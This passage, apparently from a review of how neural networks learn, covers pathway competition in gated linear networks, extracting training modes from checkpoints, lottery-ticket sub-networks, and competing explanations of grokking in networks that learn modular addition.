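No linear network can learn the XOR task, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input has zero correlation with the correct answer, so the mode equation predicts no learning. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extended the theory to such tasks by adding gates, which turn parts of a linear network on or off for each input. ReLU neurons also switch on for some inputs and off for others.

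Each pathway through the gates is a linear network that learns only from the examples that open it. For XOR, Saxe and colleagues used four pathways, each open for one of the four possible inputs. The correlations within each pathway are not zero. The loss curve closely matched those of ordinary ReLU networks with 128 hidden units that started from small weights. Because the gates determine which examples each pathway learns from, the relevant data statistic now depends on the architecture as well as the data.

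The main example is a network that receives M kinds of input and has to produce M kinds of output, in any combination. It could use a separate pathway for each of the M² combinations or send them all through a shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but a separate pathway learns only from examples of its own combination, while the shared layer learns from every example. If M is 10, sharing makes the hidden layer's weights learn 100 times faster and the outer layers' weights 10 times faster. When one network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one usually provides most of the solution.

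Unlike the independent modes in a linear network, these pathways really compete. The mode with s = 1 would follow the same curve if the mode with s = 3 did not exist. Two pathways that can correct the same error affect each other, as a simplified case shows:

da₁/dt = 4a₁(1 − a₁ − a₂)

da₂/dt = 2a₂(1 − a₁ − a₂)

If both pathways start at a strength of 0.001, the faster one ends at 0.97 and the slower at 0.03. The slower pathway would reach 1 without the faster one, which is evidence that they compete. Shares of a total cannot provide this evidence. The pathway is the natural unit here because the outcome depends on how fast each pathway learns and how much error the others leave. The outcome also depends on the starting strengths. If both start at 0.3, they end at 0.58 and 0.42, so the advantage of learning faster mostly disappears.

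The outcome of the race affects generalisation, because a shared hidden layer lets the network handle combinations it never saw in training and separate pathways do not. In simulations with 10 kinds of input and output, the shared solution won reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with rotated images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and rearranged outputs. Networks that started with large weights also learned the training combinations but failed on new ones. They trained in the lazy regime and kept separate random representations for each kind of input.

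The main gap in this theory is that the researchers choose the gates, so it predicts which of the available pathways will dominate but does not fully explain which pathways an ordinary network will form. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) continues this approach by using linear modules to analyse how ReLU networks learn features.

### Finding variables in nonlinear networks

Wang and colleagues give a general test of whether a set of variables is sufficient. The set passes if all settings of the weights that give the variables the same values also give them the same rates of change. The variables' future values can then be predicted without knowing the individual weights. In the network with two weights, the output alone fails this test. The output together with p² + q² passes, but this description is no simpler because it replaces two weights with two variables.

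In one experiment, 15 numbers were enough to predict the outputs of a ReLU network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, trained on three inputs, with an error of about 10⁻¹³. The neurons were grouped by which of the inputs switched them on, and the 15 numbers were five averages for each of the three resulting groups. A lazy approximation, which kept the initial similarities fixed, became steadily less accurate.

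The result holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs, and the researchers checked that none did during their short run. The 15 numbers do not determine the network's output for other inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these networks, any smooth description that gives the output for every input needs at least two-thirds as many variables as the network has parameters. Whether the higher-level description is much simpler therefore depends on whether it has to predict a few outputs or the whole function.

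For larger networks, researchers usually have to extract modes from a recorded run. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the parameter changes between checkpoints to find directions along which many parameters moved together. It then calculates how much the movement along each direction changed the network's outputs.

One experiment blocked these modes during training, which is the kind of intervention missing from the evidence for POLCA. A small transformer had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and predict the token that had followed it. Honarvar recorded a run, identified its most influential modes, and restarted from the same initial weights while removing movement along those modes from every update. After 7,000 steps, average accuracy on new sequences across five seeds was as follows:

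| Movement removed from the updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.7% |
| The most influential mode | 29.8% |
| The top three modes | 21.5% |
| The top five modes | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement but less effect on outputs | 86–89% |
| The top modes with their entries shuffled within each block of weights | About 96% |

The controls make it unlikely that blocking any large movement would have done the same damage. However, the network had only one task to learn, so the experiment cannot show whether blocking a mode removes one ability and spares others. It is also unclear why blocking five modes did less harm than blocking three.

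Honarvar also analysed the training of a Pythia language model with 70 million parameters. Twenty of its 50 modes accounted for about 97% of the variation in how its scores for possible next tokens changed on new text. When Honarvar instead calculated the effect of the modes at the initial weights, all 50 together accounted for none of it, which is strong evidence that this training was not lazy. The five modes that affected outputs most accounted for 73% of the variation, compared with 13% for the five with the most movement, so the amount of movement, like the steepness of the loss, was a poor guide to what training achieved.

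Yet the highest-scoring token in the 20-mode reconstruction never matched the model's first choice. With twice as many checkpoints and a more precise calculation, 80 of 100 modes gave the right token in 64% of cases, compared with 97% for the complete parameter changes. A few modes can therefore describe the overall change in the scores well but miss the small differences that determine which token scores highest.

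In the linear network, a theorist can calculate the modes from the data before training starts, whereas Honarvar's modes come from a finished run and are defined only for that run's parameters. Honarvar did not test whether similar modes appear in the same order with another random seed.

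## Small sub-networks that train as well as the whole

A mode can involve every weight in a network. The lottery ticket hypothesis proposes a much smaller unit, a sparse sub-network among the random initial weights that could have learned the task alone. If training mainly finds and strengthens such a sub-network, researchers could explain a training run by following a few per cent of the weights. Small trainable sub-networks exist, but the evidence that ordinary training works this way is weak.

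### The lottery ticket procedure

Engineers often prune trained networks, removing most of the weights with little loss of accuracy. If they then train the pruned network from new random weights, it usually does worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, went back to the original random weights instead:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
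3. Remove the weights closest to zero, typically 20% of those left.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved values.
5. Train again with the removed weights fixed at zero, and return to step 3 until the network is small enough.

After n rounds, about 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. The mask is the record of which weights to keep. A masked network with its initial values is a "winning ticket" if it learns at least as fast as the whole network and becomes at least as accurate.

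LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights, classified handwritten digits from MNIST. A sub-network with 21% of those weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the whole network. One with 3.6% still learned as fast as the whole network and was as accurate. Convolutional networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights contained sub-networks that learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks did.

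As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but gave the surviving weights new random values. With these new values, LeNet lost accuracy once only 21% of the weights remained, whereas the original tickets didn't lose accuracy until only 2.9% remained. The pattern of connections alone therefore couldn't explain the tickets' success. The tickets' weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started close to their final values.

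Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised sub-network. This would explain why large networks are easier to train, since they contain more candidate sub-networks. Frankle and Carbin presented the conjecture as untested, and their experiments do not establish it.

### Larger networks need a later starting point

The procedure failed on larger networks at their usual learning rates. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared tickets with two controls:

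| Network | Weights kept | Whole network | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.0% |

In ResNet-20, the ticket was no better than a random sub-network. Resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training made the procedure work again. For ResNet-20, values from step 500 of 63,000 were late enough. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, needed values from about 5.5% of the way through training.

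To find out why, Frankle and colleagues copied a network at some step and trained the two copies on the same data in different orders. They then measured the error at points on the straight line between the final weights, W₁ and W₂. The error barrier is

B = max_α E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

where E is the error and α runs from 0 to 1. They called a network stable if B was below two percentage points. A barrier can arise even in the network with two weights and loss ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is ½ at the halfway point, where both weights are zero.

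LeNet was stable from the start. For the other networks, the barrier between copies made at the start was as high as the error of random guessing. ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of training and ResNet-50 after 20%. Their pruned sub-networks became stable sooner, at about the checkpoint from which they could match the whole network's accuracy. Lower or gradually rising learning rates, which Frankle and Carbin had used to make sub-networks work from the start, also made the sub-networks stable from the start. The link between stability and accuracy held over a wide range of sub-network sizes but not all, because ResNet-20's sub-networks never matched the whole network with fewer than 13.4% of the weights.

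The initial weights of a large network therefore do not determine its final weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small disturbances at the start of training reliably send otherwise identical runs to different minima, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. A sub-network fixed by the initial weights therefore cannot by itself explain which minimum a run reaches. However, networks at different minima can still compute the same function, as the two solutions do in the example with two weights.

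### Signs, masks and magnitudes

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, changed one part of the procedure at a time in LeNet and three small convolutional networks. Giving the surviving weights new random values did much less harm if each weight kept its original sign. Even when the researchers set all the surviving weights in a layer to the same magnitude, keeping only their original signs, the network trained about as well as the ticket.

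They suggested that gradient descent has trouble moving weights through zero. This can happen in the two-weight network. Training reaches a = b = 1 when it starts from a = b = 0.5, but when it starts from a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, both weights shrink towards zero and training stalls.

The values of the removed weights also mattered. At most levels of pruning, the tickets did worse when Zhou and colleagues froze these weights at their initial values instead of zero. Many had been moving towards zero during the original run, so setting them to zero completed a change that training had begun, and in this sense applying a mask is a form of training. A mask that kept weights that ended up large without changing sign gave an untrained network 80% accuracy on MNIST, where guessing gives 10%. With signed constants in place of the initial weights, the best masks reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

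There are about 2^58,000 ways to keep 3.5% of LeNet's 266,000 weights, so a mask can hold a great deal of information. Although the ticket's weights were present at the start, they were chosen using information from the end of training.

Preserving only the signs of the weights had not worked for tickets in larger networks. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) traced the failure to normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations and whose parameters depend more on magnitude than on sign. They modified training so that the sub-network would still work with untrained normalisation parameters, then applied its mask and final signs to a network with new random magnitudes. A ResNet-50 with 27% of its weights reached 74.7% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the whole network, so the sub-network did not need particular initial magnitudes. However, its signs came from a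 trained network, whereas Zhou and colleagues had kept the initial signs, so this result is weaker evidence that a sub-network is ready to train well from the start.

*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) extends the experiments to networks that learn a distribution of values for each weight. In ResNet18 and VGG11, shuffling the mask within each layer or drawing new initial weights gave accuracy comparable to the ticket's. Both changes preserve the number of weights in each layer, which may be much of what those tickets contribute. In a small vision transformer, the real ticket was clearly better than either altered version.

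### Relearning an old solution

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020), Evci, Ioannou and colleagues argued that tickets succeed because they relearn the pruned network their masks came from. They tested this on a ResNet-50 pruned to 20% of its weights. After training, tickets were more than five times closer to the pruned network than were networks with the same mask but new random weights. An error barrier separated the pruned network from the randomly restarted networks but not from the tickets.

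The tickets also made similar predictions. They disagreed with the original pruned network on 9.4% of images, compared with 16.2% for networks pruned from other random starts. Combining the predictions of five tickets raised accuracy only from 75.7% to 76.3%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Combining those of five independently pruned networks raised it from 75.7% to 77.8%.

This is a strong objection to treating tickets as a general recipe for training small networks, but a weaker objection to the idea that a sub-network drives training. If the ticket had driven the original run, we would also expect it to find the same solution when trained alone, so relearning is consistent with both explanations.

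In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) explained geometrically how a mask can lead training back to an earlier solution. Fixing the removed weights at zero confines training to a flat slice of parameter space. At higher levels of pruning, a round succeeded when this slice still crossed the low-error region around the previous solution, and failed when it didn't. Training returned to that region because, from a late enough checkpoint, it was robust to disturbances as large as the pruning.

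Their account also explains why pruning has to be gradual. Suppose D weights remain, pruning moves the network a distance R, and the low-error region extends a distance r_i in direction i. If the slice had a random orientation, the fraction f that one could safely remove would be roughly

f < (1/D) Σ_i r_i²/(R² + r_i²)

If every r_i equals R, the pruning limit is 50%. If the curvature is four times higher, every r_i is half as large and the limit falls to 20%. The region becomes sharper as pruning continues, so later rounds can remove a smaller fraction. The formula predicted the results of random pruning well. Removing the smallest weights worked slightly better than random pruning, since those weights tended to lie along flatter directions. Curvature therefore helps explain how much each round can prune, which a list of a ticket's weights does not.

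### Tickets under another seed

A mask normally works only with the initial weights used to find it, partly because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Neuron 5 in one network may have the same function as neuron 12 in another. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, trained two whole networks from different seeds and matched their neurons by how similarly they responded to the training images. They used this matching to rearrange the first network's mask, then applied the mask to an early checkpoint of the second.

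In a ResNet20 pruned to 10% of its weights, the original ticket reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the rearranged mask 89.4% and the unmodified mask 88.7%. Rearranging the mask closed a little over a quarter of the gap. It worked better in wider networks, whose neurons are easier to match. Some of a ticket's structure carries over to other seeds, but finding it required training both networks first.

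Adnan and colleagues also found that some apparent barriers come from the way researchers average networks, which can shrink the variation in activations and so raise the error along the line. After correcting for this, they found only a small barrier between a whole network and its ticket, even where Paul and colleagues had reported that the two could be disconnected.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, looked for what persists at the level of features. Their small networks had to detect whether all four inputs in at least one of several groups were on. A neuron can detect a group by responding positively to all four inputs, a pattern they call a code. A neuron whose effective weights for the four inputs are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.1 is one sign change away from having the code. Each effective weight combines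 many actual weights, so removing some weights can create or destroy codes before training starts.

With half the weights in a layer of 32 neurons, tickets reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for random masks and 77.1% for the whole layer. Both kinds of mask left the same share of near-codes, about 37%. But 69% of the places where the tickets formed codes were near-codes at the start, compared with 55% for random masks. About 53% of the original run's codes reappeared on the same neuron. In related experiments, the share of codes recovered was consistently higher when they could reappear on any neuron, so the code is a more stable unit than the particular weights that carry it.

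This is probably the best evidence that training strengthens something already present. But training also produced codes in places that had looked unpromising, and some near-codes were lost, especially on neurons with many others. Bebchuk and Shavit attribute the losses to competition. A more direct test would be to remove one near-code from a crowded neuron and check whether another survives more often. Bebchuk and Shavit also knew the correct groups in advance, which researchers studying ordinary networks do not know.

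### Sufficient sub-networks and the original run

A successful ticket shows that a sub-network can train as well as the whole network, given its mask and starting values. The original network may have relied on a different sub-network, or on changes spread across all its weights. In VGG-16, even randomly chosen sub-networks matched the whole network when they kept more than about 17% of the weights. A random choice leaves out part of any given ticket, so more than one sub-network can train successfully.

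The ticket also seems to need the other weights at first. ResNet-20's ticket failed when trained from its initial weights but succeeded when trained from the weights it had after the whole network had trained for 500 steps, which suggests that the rest of the network helped to guide it. In the freezing experiment by Zhou and colleagues, leaving the other weights at their initial values did more harm than we would expect if only the ticket's weights mattered.

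To make a stronger case, researchers would need to choose the sub-network before the run, as they have tried to do with the frequencies in networks that learn modular addition. They would then freeze the other weights during training and check that the network still learned in the same way. Tickets chosen by pruning a finished network cannot pass the test of early prediction because they are identified only after training, and a list of their weights from one seed does not carry over to another.

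Researchers can also identify a sub-network from the original run by recording which weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten language models and seven algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters changed appreciably, and the sets that changed overlapped across seeds, datasets and algorithms more than chance would predict. The models were already trained before this finetuning, so the overlap isn't evidence about sub-networks in random weights. A few modes could not summarise the changes either, because in almost every weight matrix the changes spanned nearly as many independent directions as the matrix allows.

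## Networks that learn modular addition

Researchers can identify a lottery ticket only after training the network. For modular addition, a small arithmetic task, they can use mathematics to list every candidate unit before training begins. Networks that learn this task often fit their training data quickly but become accurate on new questions only much later. Researchers have explained this delay at several levels of description, and each explanation leads to predictions that the others do not.

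### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. If p is 113, then 100 + 20 = 7, because the count returns to zero at 113. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes after 6.

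The trained network arranges the numbers in circles. At frequency k, it places the number t at the angle 2πkt/p. Neighbours on the circle are consecutive numbers if k is 1, and differ by some other fixed amount at other frequencies. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 56 possible circles when p is 113. With w = 2πk/p, the network can add two angles by using

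cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single circle separates the answers poorly. The correct answer scores 1, and the nearest wrong answer on the circle scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but if all five frequencies count equally, it totals 1.40 and the correct answer totals 5.

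The evidence that the network uses this algorithm is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the layer after attention, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency. Each frequency involved many neurons (44 for frequency 14), so a frequency is a larger unit than a neuron but much smaller than the network.

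### Progress before the jump

The network's accuracy on its training questions soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the other questions stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, here a single gradient step.) Alethea Power and colleagues reported this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for hidden progress. Their restricted loss is calculated from only those frequencies in the network's scores, so it falls as the circular algorithm improves. Their excluded loss is calculated with those frequencies removed, and it measures how well the rest of the network answers the training questions.

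| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls on training questions only | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both sets | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly on test questions | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network first memorised the training questions. It then gradually built the circular algorithm, although its answers showed no sign of this. Test accuracy jumped only after the algorithm had largely formed, when the network was discarding what it had memorised.

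Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Their measures also don't explain why the network keeps changing once its training loss is close to zero.

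### Two circuits with different costs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) treat memorisation and the general algorithm as two circuits. With the −log p loss, a network that already answers correctly can still lower its loss by raising the score of the right answer. Weight decay penalises the large weights that this requires. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm (the length of the parameter vector). If the general circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly, the network will memorise first and then shift weight norm to the general circuit.

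They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit. They multiplied each table's output by an adjustable strength, which was the product of two weights, like the strength of a mode in a linear network. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn than the other table. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell without a delay.

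The theory's most distinctive predictions concern dataset size. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, but the general algorithm doesn't, because it already gives the right answer to new examples. Suppose memorising takes 0.1 units of weight per example and the general algorithm takes 100 units in total. Memorising then takes less weight only if there are fewer than 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues measured the two weight requirements separately, using networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, and networks that relied almost entirely on the circular algorithm. As predicted, only the weight needed for memorising rose with dataset size, although the amounts varied considerably between seeds.

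A network could therefore lose an ability without seeing any new data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every question until they answered perfectly, then continued training on a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining questions fell almost to zero, which they called ungrokking. The change was sharp and happened at nearly the same subset size under different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because weight decay penalizes both circuits in the same way.

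Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might keep both and reach only moderate test accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training questions, at least six ended this way. Some others stayed at moderate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for the two circuits among a network's neurons. Their main task was sparse parity rather than modular addition. The network receives 40 inputs, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of three of them without being told which three. They removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the 1,000-neuron layer. Afterwards, six neurons were enough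 to reproduce the predictions in three runs, and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons began to grow rapidly shortly before grokking, while most of the others shrank.

Merrill and colleagues also trained a transformer on modular addition and found that its first solution did slightly more than memorise the training set. Before grokking, its test accuracy matched the share of test questions whose reversed form was in the training set, so it had apparently learned that 5 + 3 has the same answer as 3 + 5. On division, where reversing the numbers changes the answer, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

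Both groups describe the circuits as competing. Varma and colleagues showed that changing the dataset changes which circuit dominates, but this could happen even if neither circuit affected the other's growth. A more direct test of competition would be to weaken the memorising circuit during training and see whether the general one then grows faster.

### The length of the parameter vector

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay with a single number, the weight norm. In their account, networks generalise well when the norm is close to some value w_c. Above that value, many settings of the weights fit the training data but generalise poorly. A network that starts with a large norm w₀ quickly finds one of these, and weight decay then slowly shrinks its weights. If weight decay has strength γ and nothing else changes the norm, the norm at time t is w₀e^(−γt), so the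 network generalises after about

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

With a starting norm of twice w_c, this time is 6.9 when γ is 0.1 and 69 when γ is 0.01. The account therefore predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data does not depend on it. Liu and colleagues confirmed both predictions in a small network that learned to imitate another.

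Enlarging the initial weights also produced grokking. A network trained this way on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST generalised long after it had fitted the training data, and the effect was weaker with film reviews and molecules. On arithmetic tasks, keeping the weight norm small throughout training almost eliminated the delay. With the molecules, however, grokking occurred without any weight decay, so something else must have moved the network towards the better solution.

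### A late change in the features

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found a clearer counterexample in modular addition itself. They trained a two-layer network with p = 23 on 90% of the questions, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm rose during training, so grokking requires neither a falling norm nor weight decay.

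On one account, training starts lazy, meaning that the network's features barely change, and becomes rich only later, when they change substantially. If the initial features suit the task badly, the network generalises only after they change. Large initial weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy. Multiplying the network's output by a large factor also makes training lazy, so changing that factor should change the delay even if the initial weights stay the same.

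Kumar and colleagues tested this on the other groups' examples. A small multiplier removed the delay that Liu and colleagues had created on MNIST, without changing the initial weight norm. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a multiplier of 0.15 made the delay almost disappear. The MNIST result is good evidence that initial weight norm matters because of its effect on laziness. The transformer result is weaker evidence against the circuit account, because that network had weight decay, and changing the multiplier also changes how much weight each circuit needs to produce a given score.

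In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues used random inputs and ranked possible sets of answers by how easily the network's initial features could fit them. The network generalised at once on the easiest set, grokked on the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th. Here they predicted grokking from how well the initial features suited the task, without referring to circuits.

They also studied a simpler task, in which a network learns the square of one combination of its inputs. The test loss depends only on the average of the hidden neurons' weight vectors and the average product of each pair of weights. Grokking occurs when these two summaries align with that combination, after the training loss is low. An aggregate description is therefore enough here, although it would not show the circles in a network that learns modular addition.

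### How far the accounts disagree

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing circuits | Below a critical dataset size, a network that has generalised will return to memorising | Varma and colleagues observed this, at a size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay | Some networks grok without weight decay |
| Weight norm | The time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay | Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a small network | The norm can rise during grokking |
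| Lazy to rich | Changing only the output multiplier can remove the delay | Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on several tasks | It does not predict the exact time of the change |

The accounts partly explain different things. The circuit account explains which solution a network should end up with after long training, while the lazy-to-rich account explains why the better solution may take so long to appear. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the lazy-to-rich account with weight norm. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one through weights that already fit the data. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift, which would explain why the delay often depends on weight decay even though some networks grok without it.

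Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete for networks that grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone can measure gradient descent's effect independently. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation, so whether grokking requires regularisation seems to depend on the architecture, the loss and the amount of data.

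Another way to reconcile the accounts is to describe training in terms of complexity. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) proposes that models move from complex solutions to simpler ones, and treats a falling weight norm as one example. This account also covers models that have no circuits, but complexity must be defined independently of generalisation in each case, or the account will fit any run that ends in generalisation. The causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation is also unsettled, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes it as unclear.

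*Position* (2025) goes further and treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point. It recommends making the initial weights or outputs smaller, or the target values larger, so that training is rich from the beginning. If this works, the delay is not a necessary stage in learning to add. The circular algorithm still needs an explanation, including why a network uses certain frequencies.

### Which frequencies survive

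In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the strength of each frequency in the network's embedding from the first step of training. The embedding is the table of vectors that represents the numbers inside the network. A random embedding contains every frequency at roughly the same strength. By the end of training, usually only three to five remained strong, and the others had shrunk almost to zero.

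A frequency's initial strength was a good but imperfect guide to whether it would survive. For each of ten initial embeddings, Ding and colleagues varied the other initial weights and the choice of training questions. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. With the same initial embedding, a frequency could survive in some runs but not others, so the embedding alone did not determine the outcome.

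They also changed the strength of one frequency before training and left the others alone. That frequency survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than average, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that initial strength itself affects survival. Research on lottery tickets lacks this kind of experiment.

Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both initial strength and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That accuracy is strong evidence only if survivors made up a larger share of the test cases than they do of all frequencies. With p = 59, for example, there are 29 frequencies, and if four survive, predicting that none will survive is correct for 86% of them.

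Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources. In support, more frequencies survived when the embedding had more dimensions, and fewer survived as weight decay increased from a low level. But the frequencies also depend on one another. When the researchers kept only one frequency, the network could not add. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. This fits the geometry, since answers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

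The analogy is weakest in the equations. Ecologists often describe predators and prey with the Lotka-Volterra equations, in which the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their numbers. Ding and colleagues fitted a general version to the strengths of the frequencies. It matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but it overfitted because it had so many coefficients. With 29 frequencies, each equation contains 435 products. When the researchers used the equations to calculate whole trajectories, errors accumulated and the results became unstable.

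A simpler set of equations worked well:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the strength of frequency i, and A_ij is the effect of frequency j on the growth of frequency i. Some of these effects are positive and others negative. Even when the fitting method set most of them to zero, the equations matched the trajectories reasonably well. Each frequency's growth therefore seems to depend on only a few others, as it should if frequencies are a useful unit of description.

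However, these equations do not describe ecological competition. When pathways compete in a gated linear network, each pathway's growth depends on its own strength multiplied by the error the others leave. In the linear equations, frequency j has the same effect on frequency i whether i is strong or close to zero. Ding and colleagues also fitted the coefficients to completed runs, and a linear system with many coefficients can reproduce many smooth curves. A negative A_ij is therefore only a hint that two frequencies compete. Testing this would require weakening one of them partway through training and measuring the effect on the other.

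### Frequencies learned in order

A frequency's initial strength matters partly because the standard task gives no frequency an advantage. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the data favor some frequencies. They represented each number a as a fixed pattern of p values, shifted by a places. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, and its Fourier coefficients give the size of each wave. The network had to produce the pattern for a + b from the patterns for a and b.

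The theory of alternating gradient flows is a two-step approximation to the training of a two-layer network that starts with very small weights. At first, all the neurons are dormant, meaning that they hardly affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error, and its weights grow. When a neuron becomes large enough to affect the output noticeably, it joins the active neurons, which adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. The dormant neurons then respond to the error that is left, and the cycle repeats.

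For modular addition, the theory predicts that the network learns the frequencies in order of their Fourier coefficients, largest first. Learning a frequency with a coefficient of size c lowers the loss by c²/p. Kunin and colleagues tested a network of 18 neurons with p = 20 and a pattern made of three waves. The formula gives the following losses:

| Frequency learned | Size of its coefficient | Loss afterwards |
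|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.56 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The network learned the three frequencies in this order, and its neurons divided into groups, each with its own frequency. A numerical version of the theory that started from the same weights closely matched the training run. In the theory, halving a coefficient makes the minimum waiting time eight times longer, other things being equal, so the steps can be far apart.

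As in the linear networks, one quantity connects the levels. The Fourier coefficient is a data statistic, the wave is a feature, and the neurons that share a frequency form a circuit. The theory predicts which feature the network will learn next and explains why, whereas the measures of Nanda and colleagues can only track features that researchers have already found in a fully trained network.

The theory does not predict which frequencies will survive in the standard task. When every number is an arbitrary symbol, all the Fourier coefficients are equal, so the data do not determine which frequencies are learned first. Similarly, in a linear network whose modes have equal singular values, only their initial strengths determine which grows first. This fits the results of Ding and colleagues, although their network was deeper and had weight decay. The best predictor may therefore be a data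 statistic in one version of the task and the random seed in another, but frequency is a useful unit in both.

Kunin and colleagues trained their network on every possible question, so it could not grok. Its neurons square their input instead of using ReLU, and the derivation assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. Their proof that the two-step procedure matches gradient descent starting from vanishingly small weights covers only a simple kind of linear network. The procedure also applies only to two-layer networks.

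### Following functions instead of components

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, examined what kind of unit weight updates correspond to. Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, including addition, and applied singular value decomposition to 20 successive updates at a time. A few directions accounted for much more of the weights' movement than the rest. The spectral edge is the boundary between the two groups.

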